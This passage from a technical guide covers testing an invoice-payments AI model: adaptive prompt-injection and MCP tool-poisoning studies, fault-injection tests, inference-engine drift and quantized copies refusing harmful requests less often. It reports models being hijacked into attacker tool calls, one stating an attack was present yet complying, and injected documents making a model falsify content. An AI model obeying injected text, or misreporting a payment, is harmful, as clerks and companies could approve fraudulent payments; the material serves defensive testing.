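Published defences often fail against attackers who know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and hijacking, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

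Newer models resist fixed attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still work. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker from Google DeepMind up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, tested without its outer filters, resisted every attempt in 66% of scenarios. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in 1%. Yet none of the public attacks in CAISI's July test had hijacked GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. A good result against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker.

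The attacker's goals in this study were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request. A model has less reason to refuse these than a payment to a strange account, so attempts at theft could succeed less often. The result also depended on the attacker's ability. Within 150 tries, attackers built on three weaker models never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon, while the strongest attacker did so in 13% of scenarios. A company that uses an automated attacker should therefore record which model the attacker ran on and how many tries it made.

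Few companies can match such an attacker. A more realistic plan is to run a fixed set of strong attacks, give a skilled tester a few days to adapt them to the complete assistant, and assume that an attacker with more time would find one that works. The company then needs to work out how much damage that attack could do.

### Tool descriptions and third-party servers

Hostile text can also reach the model before it calls any tool. Many companies connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Whoever runs an MCP server writes the descriptions of its tools, and the application puts them into the prompt. A poisoned description contains instructions that the model can follow without calling that tool. For example, a currency converter's description could change how the assistant uses the payment tool.

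*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle hostile tool data, using 1,348 cases based on 45 real servers. The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, the highest was 72.8%, and no model refused more than 3% of the time. Those models are now old. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 newer and older models and found an overall attack success rate of 22.9%, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

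The 22.9% combines outcomes of different severity. In about 65% of the successful cases, the agent issued the attacker's tool call, but the researchers recorded no contact with the attacker's server. In 23%, they confirmed contact, and in 12%, they confirmed that a secret had reached the server. The researchers therefore confirmed theft in just under 3% of all cases. A company comparing its own rate with a published one should check which of these outcomes count as successes.

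Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the models through 12 agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. None had a deliberate defence against poisoned tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of them. A scanner caught only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stated that a description contained an attack but still made the tool call the attacker wanted, so testers have to check the tool calls rather than the model's comments.

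Openly poisoned descriptions seem rare in public so far. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found none, although the scanner could have missed disguised ones. Unannounced changes were far more common. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but customers cannot tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover.

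A company can protect itself by saving a hash of each tool's name, description and schema when it approves the tool. If the hash later changes, the application should not load the tool until a person has reviewed it. The company can test this by changing one word of a description on a test server and confirming that the tool no longer loads. The hash doesn't cover the code behind the tool, so running a fixed version of the server in-house is safer for anything connected to payments.

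### Faults with no attacker

Third-party tools can also disappear. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 41.6% of the MCP servers confirmed on the public internet in one scan were gone three days later. Internal systems are more stable, but they still time out and return incomplete or old records.

Testers can't rely on such faults to turn up by chance. If 2% of payment calls time out, a run of 200 will contain about four time-outs. A better way is to replace each tool with a stand-in that returns a chosen fault on demand:

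| Fault | What the stand-in does | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out while reading | Returns an error instead of the purchase order | Retry a fixed number of times, then tell the clerk that the check is incomplete |
| Partial result | Returns 20 of an order's 35 lines and a note that more exist | Fetch the rest before comparing totals |
| Stale record | Returns last night's copy of an order, with its date, after a change this morning | Get the current version or tell the clerk that the record is old |
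| Contradictory tools | Shows an open order in one system and an email in which the warehouse reports returning the goods | Hold the payment and show the clerk both records |
| Time-out while paying | Records the payment, then returns an error | Find out whether the payment exists before trying again |

The tests with partial and stale records should also run without the note or the date. The assistant then cannot notice the fault, so a wrong payment means the tool needs repair. A search for earlier payments has the same weakness if it returns an empty list when the database is down, because the empty list looks to the assistant like proof that nobody has paid the invoice.

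The test of a time-out during payment needs a second version in which the stand-in returns the same error but records no payment. Because the error is identical, neither "always retry" nor "never retry" is right in both versions. If 20 payments a month time out and half of them have gone through, an assistant that always retries will pay ten invoices twice, and one that never retries will leave ten unpaid. The payments assistant has no tool for looking up existing payments, so even a perfect model could only guess. The company has to fix this in the design of the system.

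The usual way to prevent a retry from paying an invoice twice is an idempotency key, a label attached to each payment. The payment system stores the label and ignores a second request with the same one. The application should build the label from the supplier and invoice number. If the model generates the label, or the application creates a new one for every call, the system will treat a retry as a new payment. The tests should include an invoice that the company pays in two instalments, because both would have the same label and the system would ignore the second.

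After each run, a script should count the payments made and compare them with the assistant's reply. The assistant fails the test if it reports a payment as complete after an error and the payment never went through, because the clerk will stop looking for the problem.

### Testing permissions and confirmation steps

An idempotency key works whatever the model does, because ordinary code enforces it. Other rules enforced in code can limit the damage from a hijacked assistant. They can restrict which tools the assistant uses and what arguments it sends, and require a person's approval for certain actions.

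The simplest rule is to restrict which tools the model can use. In one of AgentDojo's defences, the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, and it can't use the others afterwards. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, this cut the attack success rate for GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. For example, an assistant asked to pay an invoice needs the payment tool, which an attacker could also exploit.

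The company therefore has to limit the arguments too. Even if the payment tool pays only approved accounts, a hijacked call can still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, so the amount also needs a limit.

Testers can check these rules without the model by sending forbidden calls straight to the payment tool, such as calls that name an unapproved supplier, exceed the limit or split one large payment into two. All of them should fail. They then repeat the hijacking tests on the complete assistant with the rules on and off, and run the ordinary tasks to see how much legitimate work the rules block.

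Narisetty and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with Qwen2.5-7B and Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a set of rules:

| AgentDojo setting | Attack success, without → with rules | Usefulness under attack, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Office | 0% → 0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

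The rules didn't reduce usefulness at the bank but halved it in the office, where no attack had worked anyway. They also required about 15 times as many model calls, because a language model writes the rules for each task and updates them as it goes. When the researchers adapted their attack to the rule-writing model, the average success rate was no higher, at 2.6%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers work for a security company and tested one weak model with one handwritten attack.

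*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different problem, the theft of secrets from a prompt. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks when application code checked the output.

Rules are hardest to write when outside data is supposed to trigger an action, as when a supplier's invoice leads to a payment. Usually the assistant prepares the payment and a person confirms it. The application should build the confirmation screen from the arguments of the tool call, because a hijacked model can write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment. Testers can check the screen by making the assistant prepare a wrong payment and seeing whether the supplier and amount shown match the tool call.

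The company should also test the clerks who confirm payments. A clerk who approves hundreds of correct payments will probably stop reading them closely. The company can plant false requests among the real ones, as it does with known errors in the review queue. If clerks reject 18 of 20 false requests in a quiet week but only 11 of 20 at the end of the month, the company should require confirmation only for new accounts and unusual amounts.

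Controls on actions don't stop a hostile document from changing what the assistant says. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), hidden instructions in compliance documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time on three small open-weight models and 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5. Most attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions failed, but every attempt to make it falsify content succeeded. A hijacked payments assistant could report that a false invoice matches its order, and a clerk who trusts the report would approve the payment. The confirmation screen should therefore show the original invoice next to the purchase order, both taken directly from the systems that store them.

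## Does the model behave the same on the software and hardware that will serve it?

A company often tests a model on one set of software and hardware and serves it to staff on another. For example, testers may send one request at a time to a rented server, while the production system handles dozens at once on a different inference engine. The model's answers can differ between the two systems even when the weights are identical.

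Some of these differences are errors. An engine may feed the model the wrong tokens or choose the next token by the wrong rule, and a tester who finds the error can correct it. Other differences come from rounding, which can make two engines produce slightly different scores even when both work properly. A company can measure these rounding differences and limit their effects, but can rarely remove them.

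### Errors in the input and settings

Many models expect a special token at the start of the text. If the chat template adds this token and the engine then adds another, the model gets an input unlike those it was trained on. Faults in how the vLLM engine built the prompt also prevented most of Kimi K2's tool calls.

Default settings cause similar problems. Some engines apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The penalty can keep a model from looping, but it can also make a payments assistant miscopy amounts and account numbers that it has to repeat exactly.

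### How rounding changes the text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Models calculate their scores from a great many such sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and combine the results, and the way they split them depends on several things:

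- **Batch size.** Engines process several users' requests together, and the GPU may divide the work differently for small and large batches.
- **Prefix caching.** Engines save their work on text that many requests share, such as the system prompt, and calculate only the rest. This changes how they divide the prompt into pieces.
- **Kernels.** These are the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. Engines use different kernels, and so do different types of GPU.

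Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why batch size makes answers unpredictable. A server gives the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests. But users can't control what others send at the same time, so a prompt may run in a batch of 3 and later in a batch of 40. The lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

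Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. For *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. Answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most diverged almost completely. This may not matter if both versions mean the same thing, but it can do harm if the changed token is "not" or the first digit of an amount.

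### When can rounding change a token?

At a temperature of zero, small rounding differences can change the chosen token only if the top two scores are nearly equal. If the top token leads the second by a margin m, it stays on top as long as every score changes by less than m/2, even if its own score falls and the second token's rises.

In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) prove a version of this rule and measure how often tokens change in practice. They recorded the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 500 questions and compared pairs of configurations that differed in only one respect. BF16 and FP16 both store numbers in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits.

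| Change | Answers with a different first token |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers to FP16 | 0.6% |
| 32-bit numbers to BF16 | 1.8% |
| Transformers to vLLM, both in BF16 | 1.0% |
| Batch of 1 to batch of 50, vLLM in BF16 | 1.0% |
| One attention kernel to another, 32-bit | 0% |
| One attention kernel to another, BF16 | 8.0% |

In the five 16-bit configurations that used the better attention kernel, answers differed from the 32-bit result only among the 39 of 500 questions where the top token led by less than 0.25 points. If only two tokens are in contention, a lead that small means a split of at most 56% to 44%.

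These figures cover only the first token of each answer, and rounding is more likely to change a longer answer. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, about 39% of 500-token answers would change somewhere.

The payments assistant is therefore most likely to change its answer on invoices where its top options have nearly equal probabilities. A confidence threshold should send those invoices to a clerk, but rounding can also change the confidence score. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) studied 180 small text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. Changing only the shape of the batch changed no categories at 32-bit precision, but in BF16 it shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. That is an extreme case, but a much smaller shift could move an invoice across the threshold for automatic payment.

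Kasa and colleagues also found that rounding changed the category only where the two leading categories were nearly tied, while changes to the model's input also altered confident answers. If a new stack changes many answers that the model used to give with high confidence, testers should look for a fault in the prompt or settings before they blame rounding.

### Five engines with the same weights

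*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of engines. The researchers ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Every run used 16-bit weights, a temperature of zero, one request at a time and the same type of GPU. The researchers also applied the chat templates themselves so that the engines' own templates couldn't affect the results.

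The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school mathematics), SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table shows the gap between the best and worst of the six scores, in percentage points.

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
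| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

Most gaps are far smaller than the largest one. Seventeen of the 20 are below 6 points, and the median is about 3.3. The ranking of the five models also matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. Pape and colleagues find this unsurprising because most of the models were far apart in score. The one exception was on GPQA, where two models that were 2.5 points apart in the reference swapped places.

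The 16.6-point gap comes from DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference and 61.87% with Ollama. The two setups gave different answers to 27.37% of the 1,319 questions. That share is larger than the drop in accuracy, so some answers must have changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to errors that a company could correct. Ollama added a start token even when they set it to use the prompt unchanged, and removing the token raised its score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty by default, and turning that off raised its score by 11.67 points. These gains come from separate tests and add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. LMDeploy also added a start token. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score from 73.54% to 78.24%, which leaves the reference and the four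 engines other than Ollama within 0.23 points of each other.

The remaining drift had no consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching raised the same model's GPQA Diamond score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers. No engine was best for every model and task, so a company can't avoid the problem by choosing the most accurate one. Some answers also changed when the total score didn't, so testers need to compare individual answers.

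The choice of engine also affected safety. The DeepSeek model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines, but Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. A company that red-teams a model on one engine and deploys it on another should therefore repeat at least the strongest attacks on the deployment engine.

The differences persisted in smaller tests with batches of four, another type of GPU and a temperature of 0.7. But the study used engine versions from 2025, and newer ones may not have the same faults. It also didn't test models with more than 30 billion parameters.

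### Why evaluations missed three faults at Anthropic

Even a model's maker can serve it badly without noticing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones. It began on August 5 and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first message, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

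The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The compiler fault sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could also change the result.

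Anthropic's checks before a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial on a small group of servers. Anthropic says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the final answer could still pass. The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal small changes, and the symptoms differed between types of hardware. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and at first nobody connected the rise in complaints with the change in traffic.

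A benchmark could have revealed little in early August. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and every one of them fails, a 500-question test loses four answers on average, or 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a 90% score. Testers would have a better chance of finding the fault by reading the failed answers, where four strange ones might stand out.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working implementations from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems. A company with several servers can do the same on a small scale by sending a few test requests to each server every day, because a test of one server won't detect a wrong setting on another.

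### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Developers of open-weight models have reason to care how others run them, since users may blame the model for a provider's mistakes. In April 2026, Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, building on its earlier tool-call test. Users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. But it also found widespread differences between its own service and other providers' that were harder to explain.

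| Check | What it does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Tests whether the service enforces limits on settings such as temperature | Ignored or altered settings |
| OCRBench | Asks the model to read text in images | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Asks questions about many kinds of image | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Sets mathematics problems with very long answers | Cache faults, or damage from quantization |
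| Tool-call test | Compares when the model calls tools, and checks the calls against their schemas | Missing, unnecessary or invalid calls |
| SWE-Bench | Has the model fix software bugs as an agent | Faults that build up over many steps |

A service has to pass the parameter check before the other tests run. The mathematics test allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because some faults in the engine's cache appear only in long outputs. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4% on it, averaged over 32 runs, so a much lower score elsewhere is a clear warning. The coding test isn't public because it depends on a separate test environment.

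The whole suite took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computing for a company that only wants to try a model, but modest for one that hosts Kimi itself, because Moonshot's guide for Kimi K2 lists 16 GPUs as the smallest set-up for long inputs.

A company that uses another model can build a similar suite from public benchmarks and its own tool calls, and leave out images if its assistant never reads them. The suite should include some long tasks even if they are expensive. The payments assistant may write only short replies, but its conversations grow with every email and order it reads.

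### Finding the cause of a difference

If a new stack gives different answers, testers can find the cause faster by checking each stage in order, from the input to the final result. They need a reference to compare against, such as the developer's original weights run in the Transformers library with the recommended settings.

| Step | Compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token ids of the complete prompt | A fault in the template, tokenizer or start token |
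| 2 | Probabilities of the next token after identical input | A wrong setting, different precision or a faulty kernel |
| 3 | Answers to the same questions at a temperature of zero | Drift that has become large enough to change the text |
| 4 | Results on the company's own tasks | Changes that matter to users |
| 5 | All of these under production load | Faults in batching, caching or routing |

Token ids, the numbers that the tokenizer produces, should match exactly, so even one difference is an error. As in the tool-call checks, testers should use a conversation that already contains calls and results. They should also print every sampling setting that the engine applies, including defaults. If the ids or settings differ, further testing is of little use until somebody corrects them.

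To compare token probabilities, both stacks should score the same fixed text, because if each generated its own, they would be continuing different texts after the first different token. The probabilities should not be expected to match exactly. Wu and Xu found that changing the engine while keeping BF16 moved the most affected score by about 0.28 points on average, while changing the attention kernel in BF16 moved it by 2.08. A difference of about 2 points deserves an explanation.

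A faulty kernel can produce results that differ only slightly from those of a correct one. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, deliberately added five kinds of rounding or precision fault to the last stage of a calculation, and a set of seven checks missed four of them completely. These faults moved the results by no more than the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers, and two correct kernels can differ by that much. Comparing probabilities is therefore a good way to find large errors, but it can't distinguish a small fault from ordinary rounding.

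Testers should count how many answers differ from the reference's, as well as how many are right. They should also run the reference a few times and compare the results, since some answers may vary even on the same stack. For each changed answer, they can look at the first token that differs. If the reference gave the top two tokens nearly equal probability there, rounding is a likely cause. If it strongly favored one token, they should go back to the first two steps.

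A serving stack can pass the general comparisons and still fail at the company's tasks, so the company then runs its own tests of accuracy, calibration, tool calls and resistance to attacks.

**Production load.** Testing one request at a time won't reveal faults that appear only in large batches. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes three tests for such faults: the same prompt at different batch sizes, short and long prompts in one batch, and prompts that share different amounts of opening text. In SGLang's normal mode, 50 trials of the third test produced up to 18 different outputs.

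Wu and Xu suggest copying live requests to the new stack and recording its answers without showing them to users. If nothing goes wrong, the new stack then serves a small share of real traffic before it takes over. This works well for the payments assistant as long as the copied requests go to a stand-in for the payment tool, because otherwise the company could pay every invoice twice.

### How batch-invariant computation works

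Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making every kernel add its numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always divide each calculation in the way that is fastest on the GPU. In the lab's test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. SGLang's version increased running time by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS.

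Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when only one request needed repeatable output. With 11 requests in normal mode, their server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required batch-invariant mode, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens a second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids much of this slowdown. It generates tokens at normal speed, then recalculates them in fixed-size groups and goes back if a token doesn't match. It does this only for requests that need repeatable output, and for more than half of requests it never had to go back.

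Support also depends on the model and hardware. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as beta. Its list of tested models included gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1 but none of the Kimi models. Batch invariance also doesn't protect against changes elsewhere in the stack, so a new GPU or software version may change the answers.

### Is repeatable output worth the cost?

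Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should stop accepting unexplained variation just because language models involve chance. If two runs of the same request never match exactly, it is hard to tell a real bug from noise. If output is repeatable, even one changed token after an update is a sign that something in the stack has changed.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue against making deterministic output the default. A model has a range of possible answers, and a tester who sees only one may miss a rare but dangerous reply. They would rather see the proportions of different answers stay stable and the answers keep the same meaning. But they accept that exact repeatability is very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

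The warning from Joshi and colleagues is sound if a company runs each test once, at a temperature of zero. It is a weaker argument against batch-invariant kernels, because these also work at higher temperatures. SGLang lets the user give each request a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. A tester can run the same attack with 50 seeds, see the variety that the researchers want to preserve, and then reproduce any run that failed.

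For most companies, repeatable output is more valuable in testing than in daily use. It helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but it doesn't make answers correct, and adding a comma to a prompt could still change the answer. The mode that makes output repeatable also replaces some of the kernels, so a company that tests with it and then turns it off for speed is no longer running the software it tested. The final tests should run in whichever mode will serve the users.

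An accounts department may have a stronger reason to pay for reproducible output in production, because an auditor might ask why the assistant approved a payment. Rerunning the request would show whether the stack still gives the same answer, but the company would need to keep the old stack. It can answer most such questions more cheaply from a log of the original conversation and tool calls.

### What can a provider's customer test from outside?

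A customer of a hosting provider usually can't see the token ids or the kernels, so they can't carry out the first steps of the diagnosis. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers can save money by serving a smaller or quantized version under the original name. Its experiments also cover providers that add a hidden system prompt or substitute a completely different model.

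The customer can still compare the provider's answers with a trusted reference, such as the developer's own service or a copy the customer runs for a day on rented GPUs. Suppose the reference has a 70% probability of answering "yes" to a fixed question. If the provider serves the same model with the same settings, 100 independent requests should produce about 70 yeses. A count outside 61 to 79 would then occur less than 5% of the time, and a count of 50 would be strong evidence that the provider's setup differs from the reference.

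Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, turn this idea into a fuller test. The provider only has to return text, while the reference has to supply token probabilities. One part repeats short questions, as in the example, and measures the average difference. The other has the provider's model write a long passage and calculates how surprising each token is to the reference:

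excess surprise = −log(probability of the chosen token) − average of −log(probability) expected at that point

If the provider's model matches the reference, the excess averages about zero over a long passage. Wu and colleagues repeated the measurement 20 times for each service and looked at the worst runs, because a provider may send most requests to a good server and a few to a bad one.

They applied the test to seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. But for services whose worst runs were far from the reference, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, fell as the tasks gave more opportunity for a bad run. One possible reason is that a brief fault can ruin a long task but spoils only one short question. Seven services are too few to settle this, but the result is a good reason not to judge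 a provider by a question-and-answer benchmark alone.

These methods can't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantization, another engine or an older version of the weights. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the correct model. Customers can make this harder by writing new questions that resemble their ordinary work. *Ventor-QTest* doesn't cover tool calls, so those need a separate comparison, like the one in the Kimi Vendor Verifier.

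Several simpler checks require no reference probabilities:

- Send settings whose effect is easy to see. With a limit of 20 output tokens, for example, a long answer shows that the service ignored the limit.
- Repeat a few tests at busy and quiet times, and in new sessions, because follow-up requests may keep going to the same server.
- Search ordinary replies for unexpected alphabets, broken formatting and sudden changes in length.

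Besides the provider, model and date, a customer should record the settings and any version code the service returns, as Pape and colleagues recommend. Customers of a marketplace should also record which provider handled each request and whether the marketplace switched providers after an error.

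## Does a quantized copy keep the original's safety behaviour?

Many quantized copies refuse harmful requests about as often as the original, but some refuse far fewer, and ordinary quality scores don't show which ones. Quantization is a bigger change than the rounding differences that make two inference engines give different outputs, because it changes the weights themselves before any calculation starts.

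### How 4-bit rounding works

Four bits can represent only sixteen values. A quantizer therefore splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own sixteen values. The simplest method spaces them evenly between the group's lowest and highest weight. If those are −0.30 and 0.45, the step is 0.75 / 15, or 0.05, and each weight moves to the nearest available value:

| Original weight | Stored value | Rounding error |
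|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.13 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| −0.21 | −0.20 | +0.01 |

One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20, the step would be 0.10, and both 0.12 and 0.13 would become 0.10.

The file also stores each group's step and starting point. At 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model with 70 billion weights takes about 39 gigabytes instead of 35.

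| Name | Usual precision | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF | About 2 to 8 bits | A file format for llama.cpp, with levels such as Q4_K_M that give some parts of the model more bits than others |
| AWQ | 4 bits | Uses sample texts to find the weights that affect the output most, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less |
| GPTQ | 4 bits | Rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error, also using sample texts |
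| FP8 | 8 bits | Stores floating-point numbers, with finer steps near zero, and often applies to intermediate results as well as weights |

Recent hardware also supports 4-bit floating-point formats, such as MXFP4 and NVFP4. Two 4-bit copies of one model can therefore contain quite different weights.

### Why nobody may have tested the copy

Developers usually evaluate the model they trained, but someone else often makes the 4-bit copy later with a single command. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that people usually check only the copy's capability. Independent assessments often don't test the copy's safety either, because they tend to cover only one precision, as CAISI's did for GLM-5.2.

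A company may also test quality first and run safety tests only if something looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether that shortcut is safe.

### When quality holds and refusals fall

The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Kadadekar measured text quality partly by how closely answers resembled reference texts, and safety partly by how often the model refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality either improved or fell by less than 2 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the 2-point quality limit.

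| Format | Copies | Quality held, refusals fell | Largest change in refusals, by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, refusals fell by 68 points while one quality score rose by 8.5. Losing precision is unlikely to make a model that much better, so the rise is also a reason to distrust the score. A company could not fix the problem by choosing another quality measure, because every quality measure moved in the same direction as each safety measure in some models and in the opposite direction in others.

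The number of copies counted as dangerous depends on how the study measured refusals. The 68-point fall comes from its direct refusal measure, while the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points on the LLM judge's scores. On those scores, the largest change for Q3_K_S is below the study's 10-point cutoff. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a second judge changed none of the ten classifications, but no person checked the labels. The largest losses are too big for these doubts to matter much.

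### An index for deciding which copies to test

Kadadekar noticed that when a quantized copy refused less often, its remaining refusals also began in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index scores this using four changes from the original: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the number of different openings, how evenly the replies spread across them, and the average length of a refusal. The index is the sum of these changes, each rescaled to between 0 and 1 and weighted by how closely it tracked the loss of refusals.

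A cutoff of 0.10 flagged all ten dangerous or borderline copies for full safety testing and left 23 of the 45 quantized copies in the low-risk group. But the index's weights, scale and cutoff all came from those 45 copies. For example, the scale depends on the most extreme copy in the set. If openings became 10 points more varied, that part of the score would be 0.2 if the largest change in the set was 50 points, but 0.5 if it was 20 points. A company with other models or software would have to recalibrate the index using copies whose safety it had already measured.

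The index also saves less work than it seems to, because computing it requires the copy's replies to harmful requests, which a company could grade directly.

### A controlled test of three small models

Kaya studied 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and registered the main tests before collecting their data. Kaya gave the original and the copy the same prompts to compare them case by case. In one setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured whether the model continued into harmful content. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts and began its own reply.

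An 8-bit copy served as the control. It predicted reference text almost exactly as well as the original, but in the first setting only 7% to 35% of its replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed in either direction on 3% to 10% of prompts, a share known as churn. These changes largely cancelled out, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. Churn of 8% after quantization is therefore not enough to show that a company's model has become less safe.

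The table shows how much more often each 4-bit copy complied than its original, in percentage points.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
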